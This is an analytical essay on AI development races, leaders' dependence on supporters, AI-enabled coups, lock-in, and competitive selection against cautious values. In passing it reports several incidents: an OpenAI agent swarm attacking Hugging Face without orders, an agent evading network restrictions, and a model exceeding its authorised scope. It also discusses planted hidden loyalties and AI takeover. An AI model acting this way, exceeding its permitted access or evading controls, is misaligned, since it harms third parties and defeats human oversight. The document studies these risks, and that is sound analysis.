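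These results depend heavily on how dangerous the shortcuts are. If the same shortcuts carried a tenth of the risk of disaster, the careless team would be in charge after 81% of the races that ended well with capability between 0 and 1, and after 67% with capability between 0 and 2. Competition is therefore most likely to put careless people in power when a shortcut gives a large advantage and rarely ruins whoever takes it. Ignoring the possible interests of digital minds would be such a shortcut, but skipping tests that might reveal an AI plotting to escape human control might not be, if that danger is as great as those who worry about it believe.

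### Races between states

States can also deploy a dangerous technology before they know how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when they would. A state that waits learns to reduce the risk, but its rival may act first, and a disaster harms both. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state leaves the technology alone unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close to the leader, it cuts corners for a chance to win, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

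A simplified calculation shows why hostility and capability both matter. Suppose a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e. A laggard that waits will almost certainly be beaten, so its expected loss is about e. If it deploys at once, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Deploying at once is the better choice when e is greater than d/(p + d). If the chance of disaster is 10% and the chance of winning is 40%, e must exceed 0.2. If the chance of winning is only 2%, e must exceed 0.83.

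When states differ in hostility, a race favours the more hostile ones. If two states are equally far behind, only the one that fears its rival's victory more will gamble, and so only it has a chance of winning. A government that thinks a rival's success almost as bad as a catastrophe seems poorly suited to dividing the resources of space, since it would be especially reluctant to leave that rival a share.

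Safety research can also backfire in this model. If competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies because of the danger, making those technologies somewhat safer may persuade them to go ahead, cancelling part or all of the benefit.

### What the developers did in 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has tried to compete on safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and it once included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is known,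 the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both later stopped some of their work. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). After an agent evaded network restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

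In the race models, a disaster happens once and ends the race, so no team can learn from a small accident like the attack on Hugging Face. The real accidents embarrassed the companies and made a danger harder to discount, and the companies slowed down without any treaty. This suggests that early, minor accidents can restrain a race, though the pauses whose length is known lasted only weeks.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree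 on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first proposal. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

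Other companies supported the idea more readily than they changed their plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow its pace and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. The technology writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

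Both reactions resemble high enmity in the model of races between states, and Amodei's terms do little to lower it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he wants tighter controls on the advanced chips China can buy. If those controls left China far behind, Stafford and colleagues' result suggests that it would have little reason to take risks. If they left it close behind, it could become the frustrated and capable laggard that takes risks. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

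On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five parts. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block training or release. Evaluators would work inside every leading company. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

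Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also adopted its own 14-day waiting period before a new model can help develop later ones. According to Diario TI, he described these measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them. Six weeks is only about a tenth of the shorter of the two delays he had hoped for in September.

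Other developers were still releasing new models in early December. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan, says that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and that Anthropic had paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei's September essay. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect their secrets.

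### Whether races replace cautious developers or change them

Anthropic's growth is evidence against the idea that competition eliminates cautious developers, since it has the strongest public commitment to caution of the leading companies. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* relays a report that the company told investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

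OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects a recent period over a whole year, was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) put it near $70 billion in late September, citing unnamed sources. The companies' figures are not exactly comparable, and OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's third-quarter figure are unaudited. But Anthropic, once much smaller than OpenAI, now seems to be about the same size.

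Anthropic grew very fast while loosening its rules, but its revenue had already grown twelvefold in 2025, before it dropped its pledge to pause, so it is doubtful that the loosening caused the growth. The growth also doesn't show that caution did little to hold the company back, because a pledge to pause has little effect until the conditions for pausing are met. Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because keeping it would soon have slowed it down.

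Amodei ran Anthropic both before and after it adopted version 3.0 of its rules, and investors would find it hard to remove him. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, a short news report on the company's prospectus, seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Competitive pressure therefore probably affected the company through its leaders' incentives.

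The two waiting periods give a rough idea of how strong those incentives are. Amodei chose 14 days for his own company but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of all developers. If he thinks the longer period is right, competition has shortened his company's waiting period by about 80%, even though he made both decisions with the same beliefs. Some of the gap may have other causes, since a company trying an unfamiliar rule might start with a short period anyway, and a law covering every developer has to allow for careless ones.

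Anthropic's spending plans add to the pressure. IBTimes UK reports that its prospectus discloses at least $265.6 billion in guaranteed payments for computing and infrastructure up to June 2030. That is about $66 billion a year, close to its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company with such commitments has to keep its customers, so a long pause would cost it far more in 2027 than it would have in 2024. Even people who want to become cautious again later will find it harder.

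Investors may be more tolerant than this suggests. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, to well above their IPO price. Investors may have valued the lower risk or expected a law that would also bind competitors, but a one-day change in share price is weak evidence for either explanation.

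Some replacement does happen inside companies, when the people who worry most leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. If enough people like him leave, the remaining staff will be less cautious on average, even if nobody changes their mind. But worried employees can also start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, which keeps cautious people in the race but adds another team to it.

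This evidence comes from a few companies over less than a year. So far it fits better with a race that makes cautious developers less cautious than with one that replaces them. If so, rules that bound every competitor might restore much of the caution, because the leaders who would have to follow them already say they want them. Anthropic's delay will provide a better test. If Google and others take its customers while it waits, developers will start to lose their leading positions by being cautious.

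### The case for joining a race

The usual defence of joining the race is that someone will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends a more general version of this aim, trying to ensure that those with the most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. Amodei argues in his first essay that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. In the second, he says stopping is infeasible and undesirable.

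Amodei says his strategy, which he calls the "race to the top," is meant to make other companies safer, not simply to finish first. Anthropic adopts a careful practice, and people who value it choose to work there. Amodei asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was why they chose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that leading gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

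In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, Amodei is claiming that precautions can raise a team's capability by attracting talent and customers. If precautions restored half the capability they take away, the careless team that beat the careful one in 82% of races would win 68%. If they restored all of it, the careless team would win half. Anthropic's growth makes it plausible that some precautions fully make up for the capability they take away. Customers want developers to keep hackers out and stop models from misbehaving. A long delay before release appeals to them less, because they have to wait for the product.

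Without such a benefit, a careful team that joins a race rarely wins it. Suppose four teams always give up 0.2 for safety, and a fifth team joins that gives up 0.6. The newcomer wins fewer than 2% of races if capability runs from 0 to 1, and about 7% if it runs from 0 to 2. It can improve its chances by becoming much more capable than the others or by lowering its standards to match theirs, but lowering its standards removes the main reason for joining.

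A newcomer may also make things worse without winning. In the original model, where all teams have the same preferences, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53% when µ = 2, enmity is at its maximum and everyone knows everyone's capability. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself. He considers the safety standard at the "top" of Amodei's race far too low to justify this. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise other companies' standards without being in the lead, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

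Any company or state can argue that it must win because its rivals would handle AI badly. One that believes this has high enmity, in the models' terms, and in both models high enmity makes teams cut corners. Some of them may be right about their rivals, but each developer judges its own trustworthiness, and in the Essex experiment people who volunteered to lead tended to overrate themselves.

Several critics therefore focus on who should have the power to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking for a slower race is currently winning it. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself or Amodei to have so much power. Amodei has since called for binding law, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the essay discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the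 officials who could then switch it off. He expects rules written for a few rich laboratories to protect them from newcomers. Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. If Anthropic concluded before 2030 that it had to stop, it would also have to decide what to do about the computing it had already promised to buy.

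## How AI changes whom a ruler depends on

The leaders of a company or state that wins a race still depend on other people. A president needs soldiers who obey and officials who come to work, and a chief executive needs engineers, investors and customers. Any of them can refuse or leave, so even a selfish leader has to give them something. Premise 4, that the winners' power would be narrow or lasting enough to matter, depends largely on how much of these people's work AI could do.

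### What a ruler has to give supporters

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, explain leaders' policies by the number of people they must please. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can reward coalition members with private goods that only they receive, such as cash or government contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Their selectorate theory predicts that leaders with larger coalitions will provide more public goods.

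Suppose a ruler stays in power by sharing the budget equally among key supporters, but could spend $5 million of it on a water system worth $20,000 to each resident. With ten supporters, the system would cost each of them $500,000, so they would rather have the money. With 1,000 supporters, it would cost each of them only $5,000, so the ruler builds it, and everyone else gets clean water too. In this example, rulers start building once they need more than 250 supporters.

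A ruler only has to give supporters enough to match a challenger's offer, and can keep the rest of the budget. Suppose the selectorate has 10,000 members, and a challenger promises to build the water system and share the other $95 million among a coalition the same size as the ruler's. Supporters who change sides can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. If it has ten members, each defector has one chance in 1,000 of receiving $9.5 million. If it has 1,000 members, each has one chance in ten of receiving $95,000. Either way, the average payment is $9,500 per defector. The water is worth another $20,000 to each of them, so the ruler has to match an offer worth $29,500.

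| Winning coalition | Water system? | Cash per supporter | Total cost | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | $29,500 | $0.3 million | $99.7 million |
| 1,000 | Yes | $9,500 | $14.5 million | $85.5 million |
| 5,000 | Yes | $9,500 | $52.5 million | $47.5 million |

The ruler can spend the money in the last column on anything, so the ruler's own values matter most when the coalition is small. A large selectorate also helps the ruler, because it makes each supporter easier to replace. If the selectorate had a million members, the gamble of changing sides would be worth $95 instead of $9,500. Under the tsars, only aristocrats could hold senior office in Russia. The Communists opened those posts to everyone, so Stalin could replace any subordinate with almost anybody, and his subordinates were very submissive.

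Tests of the theory have mostly supported it, though its critics dispute some of them. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared Tanzanian districts. They found that districts with small winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, which they class as private goods, while districts with large coalitions got better health care and more household electricity. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised the statistical methods behind the theory's main international results. The theory's creators accepted the part of the criticism about how they had handled control variables, but maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide.

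Another political scientist, Jessica Weeks, objects that members of a small coalition usually have some power of their own, based on seniority or competence, so they don't necessarily lose everything when the ruler falls. If she is right, today's dictators are less secure than the theory implies. AI could make the theory more accurate, because a general whose troops are machines has much less bargaining power.

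Cao and Ward, in *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, argue that the effect of coalition size on public goods depends on state capacity and on how long leaders expect to stay in power. Many public goods need a capable state to plan and deliver them, and leaders who expect to lose power soon have little reason to start projects that take years to produce results. AI could make states more capable and lengthen leaders' time horizons. A dictator who has competent AI officials and expects to rule for decades might well build good hospitals, so a smaller coalition need not always mean worse services.

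### When machines do the work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think whole populations may owe more of their influence over states and companies to the need for human work than to votes and consumer choices. Influence from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to extend schooling and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with helping to turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

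AI could weaken each of these ties. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US output for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, that share would fall, and governments would come to rely on taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources, need little from their citizens, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Better surveillance could also let a government find and stop protesters before they became a threat.

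Suppose the water system made workers healthier, and they paid $6 million more in tax as a result. Even the ruler with ten supporters would then build it, because the extra tax would exceed its cost. If machines did most of the work and the extra tax came to only $1 million, that ruler would not build it.

Cheaper production could have the opposite effect. If AI cut the cost of the water system to less than $200,000, ten supporters would want it for their own sake, and everyone else would benefit. Great wealth could therefore make up for a shrinking coalition, at least for goods that supporters want and can't keep to themselves. Wealth can't do this when the ruler needs nobody, because people then get clean water only if the ruler cares whether they have it.

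Rulers withhold some public goods that cost almost nothing, such as freedom of assembly and information, because they help opponents organise. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith modelled leaders who fear a revolution and can either suppress these freedoms or appease potential revolutionaries with more public goods. Their choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. A government that lived on AI profits would lose little if angry citizens stopped working, so it would have less reason to appease them. Even a very rich country that paid generous pensions might then have no free press.

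*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes ways a small group could seize a state quickly. AI soldiers and officials might be loyal to one leader instead of the law. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people deploy, believing them neutral. A few people might have sole access to AI good enough at strategy, hacking or weapons design to overthrow a government.

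All three reduce the number of people who have to agree. Suppose a coup needs ten accomplices, each has an even chance of agreeing, and one refusal stops it. The coup would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If machines replaced nine of the accomplices, it would succeed half the time. This exaggerates the difference, because real plotters choose people who are likely to agree and people often join once others have, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer who might refuse.

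A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI depends on the AI to obey. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power this way would make it easy for a misaligned AI to take over, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without orders from anyone at OpenAI, which suggests the danger is real. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a foreign hacker who broke into an automated army could disable it or take command of it.

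The ruler would also depend on the people who trained the AI and could change it. There might be a few dozen of them, a winning coalition of a sort, and the ruler would have to pay them well or find ways to do without them. Chip suppliers would have less influence, because they could refuse to sell more chips but couldn't take back the ones the ruler already had.

People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and ministries to hand work over to AI because it can be cheaper and faster, doesn't tire and, if its owners keep it under control, doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. Organisations that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind those that didn't. Control might pass to the AI systems because people couldn't check so much fast and complex work, leaving politicians only nominally in charge. Taxing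 AI profits and sharing the money among citizens would replace their wages, but they would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they assume AI improves without interruption. If progress stopped when AI could do nine jobs in ten, and the remaining jobs were essential and hard to learn, the people in them could bring a country to a halt, as air traffic controllers can close its airports today. They might have more leverage than before, because so much else would depend on them. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore greatest when automation is nearly complete.

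### Who gains from each route

A head of state already commands the army and the civil service, so automating them would let that person rule with fewer supporters without openly breaking the law. Each purchase of drones or software could pass for modernisation. Heads of state have already won elections or risen through parties, and those who used machines against their own citizens would be the ones most willing to break the rules. Robot production is a constraint for now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put world production of humanoid robots at perhaps 10,000 a year in 2025, when several countries had armies of more than a million people. Small drones are much easier to mass-produce. The paper estimates that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.

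Somebody inside an AI company could plant a hidden loyalty in its systems without followers or votes, needing only access during training and the skill to escape notice. The contest formula from "Which people seek power and win it" doesn't describe this route well. Suppose 50 employees could plant a hidden loyalty, and each has one chance in 1,000 of trying. The chance that somebody tries is about 5%, and whoever does is very unusual within the group. Who takes this route therefore depends almost entirely on willingness to act, whereas elections and promotions also depend on talent, luck and other people's opinions. A chief executive could misuse the same access more openly, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers it possible that a leading company could build an automated army from scratch.

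Owners of capital could gain power legally. As wages shrank as a share of income, most new income would go to people who own companies, machines and land, and ownership is already less equal than income. Nobody could catch up by working hard, so the advantage would go to people who were rich early and who reinvest. Suppose automated factories can double their number every two years, and one owner uses three quarters of them to build more factories while another uses half. The first owner's stock would grow by 75% every two years and the second's by 50%, so if they started level, the first would have nearly five times as many factories after 20 years. Giving money away or spending it on other people's welfare would slow the growth of an owner's wealth in the same way.

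Wealthy owners can't settle a deferred choice unless the government lets them. The state can tax them or take their factories, and they rely on it to protect their property. But if a government got most of its revenue from three or four companies, their owners might become its winning coalition.

These routes may also remove a check on disagreeable people. In the study that followed students into their careers, disagreeable people gained no more power than others, because intimidation helped them about as much as losing allies hurt them. Suppose intimidation raised the correlation between disagreeableness and winning power by 0.1, and losing allies lowered it by 0.1. If allies stopped mattering, the correlation would rise from zero to 0.1, and the winner among a thousand contestants would be 0.32 standard deviations more disagreeable than the average contestant. This modest shift applies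 much more to the head of state and the insider than to the owner, who may still need customers and partners.

Hayek thought regimes that gave cruel orders would promote people willing to carry them out. A regime that can use machines instead no longer has to fill its offices with cruel people, who might succeed the ruler, or worry that decent people will refuse.

### Loyal advisers and competent ones

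Rulers who fear betrayal have long had to put up with poor advice. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, explain this with a model in which a ruler chooses a chief adviser, knowing that an enemy may later ask the adviser to join a plot. Able advisers are dangerous because they are better at judging which plots will succeed.

Suppose half of all plots against a ruler are strong and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and succeed 20% of the time. Joining a successful plot is worth 1 to an adviser, and joining a failed one costs 2. An adviser who can't tell the plots apart would win half the time, for an average result of −0.5, and so stays loyal. A shrewd adviser joins only the strong plots, which are worth 0.4 on average, and so betrays the ruler half the time an enemy asks. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, particularly weak and vulnerable ones,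 hire mediocre people they can trust over more competent ones.

If AI advisers were reliably loyal, rulers wouldn't have to give up talent to get loyalty. Dictatorships would lose one of their old disadvantages against countries that can appoint talented people without fear, and mediocre officials would no longer limit the damage a dictator could do. Better advice might also improve the dictator's decisions, as "Whether the winners would decide well anyway" discusses.

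Rulers who depend on AI might still have to choose between competence and loyalty. People find it harder to check the loyalty of a more capable AI, so a nervous ruler might prefer an older, weaker system that engineers understand better. If Egorov and Sonin's result carries over to AI, the least secure dictators would choose the weakest systems, and more secure governments would pull ahead of them.

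### Whether an early lead would last

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a toy model to show how a small lead could become overwhelming. Let an economy's size at time t be exp(tⁿ), where n is greater than 1, so that growth keeps speeding up. Two countries follow the same path, but one is ahead by a fixed time c. The ratio of their economies is

exp((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ).

With n = 2 and c = 1, the leader's economy is about 20 times the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. With steady growth (n = 1), the ratio stays at about 2.7.

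The follower will reach the leader's current size after a delay, so the size of the lead depends on how much the follower will grow in that time. Six months is the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead in AI. If economies grow at 3% a year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.5% larger than the follower. If they double every year, it makes the leader 41% larger, and if they double every month, 64 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated factories and robots could double industrial output every few years or even months, and perhaps within weeks or days at the peak. Yearly and monthly doubling both fit that forecast.

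Small differences can also add up at ordinary growth rates, over a longer period. By one calculation, if the US economy had grown at about 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, half its actual rate, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

The model leaves out several things that would shrink a lead. Followers can copy or steal what leaders invent, which reduces c. Growth can't speed up forever, and the follower starts to close the gap once the leader runs into physical limits. A follower that saw the gap widening might also go to war before its position became hopeless. To keep its advantage, a leader would have to turn it into something more durable while it lasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest buying up rare minerals, building solar farms on the high seas, filing patents on a huge scale and shaping international rules.

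Holding a lead long enough could amount to lock-in, even if society kept changing afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives the example of the United States or China coming to dominate the world. The victor's government might later look quite different, but its victory would still have ruled out many futures.

MacAskill argues that a ruler could build up to permanent control in stages. A world government that was very likely to hold power for 10 years could use that time to make another 20 years very likely, and then use those to secure a further 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Later technology could remove the things that usually end regimes. Longer lives would postpone the ruler's death, and the regime could compare its AI enforcers with a stored original to see whether their goals had drifted. It might also choose the preferences of the next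 generation, and then it wouldn't need to watch them.

Whether this works depends on how the risk of failure changes from stage to stage. If every stage carries the same 10% risk, the regime has a 59% chance of getting through five stages, or 310 years, and a 35% chance of getting through ten, or about 10,000 years. It lasts a very long time on average but eventually falls. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. To reach escape velocity, a ruler's methods of control must therefore keep improving faster than new threats appear.

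Keeping AI police and soldiers loyal is hardest at the beginning, when AI is changing fastest. A regime that keeps its first trusted AI will soon have outdated forces. If it upgrades, it has to check the loyalty of each new model, which may be better than the last at hiding its aims. A regime with strong rivals abroad can't safely keep the old model. The argument that AI could entrench a regime is therefore much more convincing for a single world power than for one of several competing states, though MacAskill also thinks rival powers could each become entrenched if defence grew much easier than attack.

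He accepts that some dictators might give up power or reconsider their values. But he points out that rulers have often used purges to entrench themselves, and that longer lives would give even a purely selfish ruler more reason to stay in power.

### How concentrated AI capability is now

So far no company has turned a lead into lasting dominance. In the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 results for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in the first version of the foundation's March paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 far surpassed it in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 in September. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 points in early September on an index that combines many tests. By the end of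 the month Anthropic had a model at 58.

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the state of the art by around three months on average (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*). A gap remained in September 2026. Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, which is nearly 12 points below Anthropic's best model. These scores don't directly show the delay in months.

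If the lead keeps changing hands, the company in front when a deferred choice comes due will be there partly through lucky timing, which weakens the link between a leader's traits and winning. A close race also makes a sudden takeover harder, because rivals have similar tools to detect or resist it. But it encourages each company to cut corners, as the race models showed, and the contenders are still a handful of companies in two countries.

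Cheap, capable open-weight models make it harder for one company to dominate the world, but easier for any dictator to automate the police without a foreign company's permission.

Public scores may also understate the leaders' advantage, since companies keep some abilities to themselves. OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). The restriction keeps these abilities from criminals, but it also gives a few people the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Most people who download a model also can't run millions of copies of it, because that takes data centres. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex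 spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Computing power is therefore much more concentrated than the models, and a government or company that controlled enough of it could keep a lead even if everyone had the same software.

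## Whether competition favours some values over others

Power can also shift without a coup, an election or a race that anyone clearly wins. If groups that care little about safety grow faster than groups that care a lot, they will control a larger share of the world's money and machines, even if nobody changes their mind. A choice left open for long enough would then fall to the groups whose values had helped them grow fastest. For premise 3, it matters how strongly a group's values affect its growth and how long the resulting shift in power takes.

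### How an average can fall when nobody changes

In 1970 George Price, an American geneticist working in London, published an equation that separates this kind of change from changes of mind. Suppose each group has some amount, z, of a trait, and multiplies its resources by a growth factor, w, over a certain period. A bar marks an average, weighted by resources. The change in the average trait is

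Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the effect of selection. It is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. The other term is the average change inside the groups, Δz, weighted towards faster-growing groups.

Suppose three groups start with equal resources. Their caution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and in each round they multiply their resources by 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. The most cautious group is 0.4 above the average in caution and 0.5 below it in growth, so the product of its deviations is −0.2. The product is also −0.2 for the least cautious group, and 0 for the middle group. The covariance between caution and growth is the average of these products, −0.133. Dividing it by the average growth of 1.5 gives −0.089, so average caution, weighted by resources, falls from 0.50 to 0.41 in the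 first round. The groups now hold 22%, 33% and 44% of all resources, and a second round lowers the average to 0.33. After ten rounds the average is 0.12 and the most cautious group holds less than 0.1% of all resources, although no group has changed its values and the most cautious group has as much as it started with.

Changes of mind within groups can offset selection. If every group had become 0.1 more cautious during the first round, average caution would have risen to 0.51. Changes of mind can also add to selection, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but remained one of the leading developers. Most of the evidence on AI companies so far is about changes within groups.

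Price's equation holds for any set of numbers, so it can't show that cautious groups grow more slowly. Showing that takes evidence or argument about which traits help groups grow.

### Futures that almost nobody would have chosen

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still be good. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count as evolutionary. His main historical example is farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. The others had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Humanity couldn't have chosen otherwise, because Stone Age people had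 no way to coordinate across the world.

Competition could produce such a future by making some set of practices permanently advantageous once technology stopped changing. It could also change what people value. That would weaken the case for deferral more, because people could hold a completely free long reflection and still reach conclusions that earlier competition had shaped.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined how far this might go. In one of his scenarios, people copy their brains into software and then save money by outsourcing mental tasks, starting with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose out. The resulting society might be rich and very complex but have nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers are still conscious, but those who make time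 for jokes, love or games lose out to those who only work.

Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He argues that past progress doesn't guarantee we will avoid them, because people don't yet behave as selection would eventually make them behave. Most men, for instance, don't want to father as many children as possible through sperm banks. He also cites the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, whose women had about nine children each according to a 1953 study. If every child survived and stayed in the faith, such a community would grow 4.5-fold each generation. Starting at one millionth the size of a population that only replaced itself, it would catch up in a little over nine generations.

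Hutterite families have since become much smaller. Children don't reliably copy their parents, and this has often interrupted selection in human history. Software would remove that obstacle, since a copy has the same preferences as the original. Bostrom thinks a population of uploaded minds could double in days or less.

Values can lose a competition without disappearing. The most cautious group in the example above kept all its resources, but its share of the total fell almost to nothing. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because the faster growers would take the resources of space that others would have used better. He also doubts that the slower growers could protect their own resources forever.

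Assadi offers evidence on the other side, noting that many practices survive today although they seem to be a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, which do more harm to their workers' health. But he attributes this tolerance to two conditions that may not last. People now live far above subsistence and can afford inefficient choices, which might end if population caught up with wealth. Technology also changes so fast that the best practices of one period have no time to spread before the next begins. A commenter on *moloch and the pareto optimal frontier* similarly guesses that competitiveness and human values will improve together until technology matures and then diverge.

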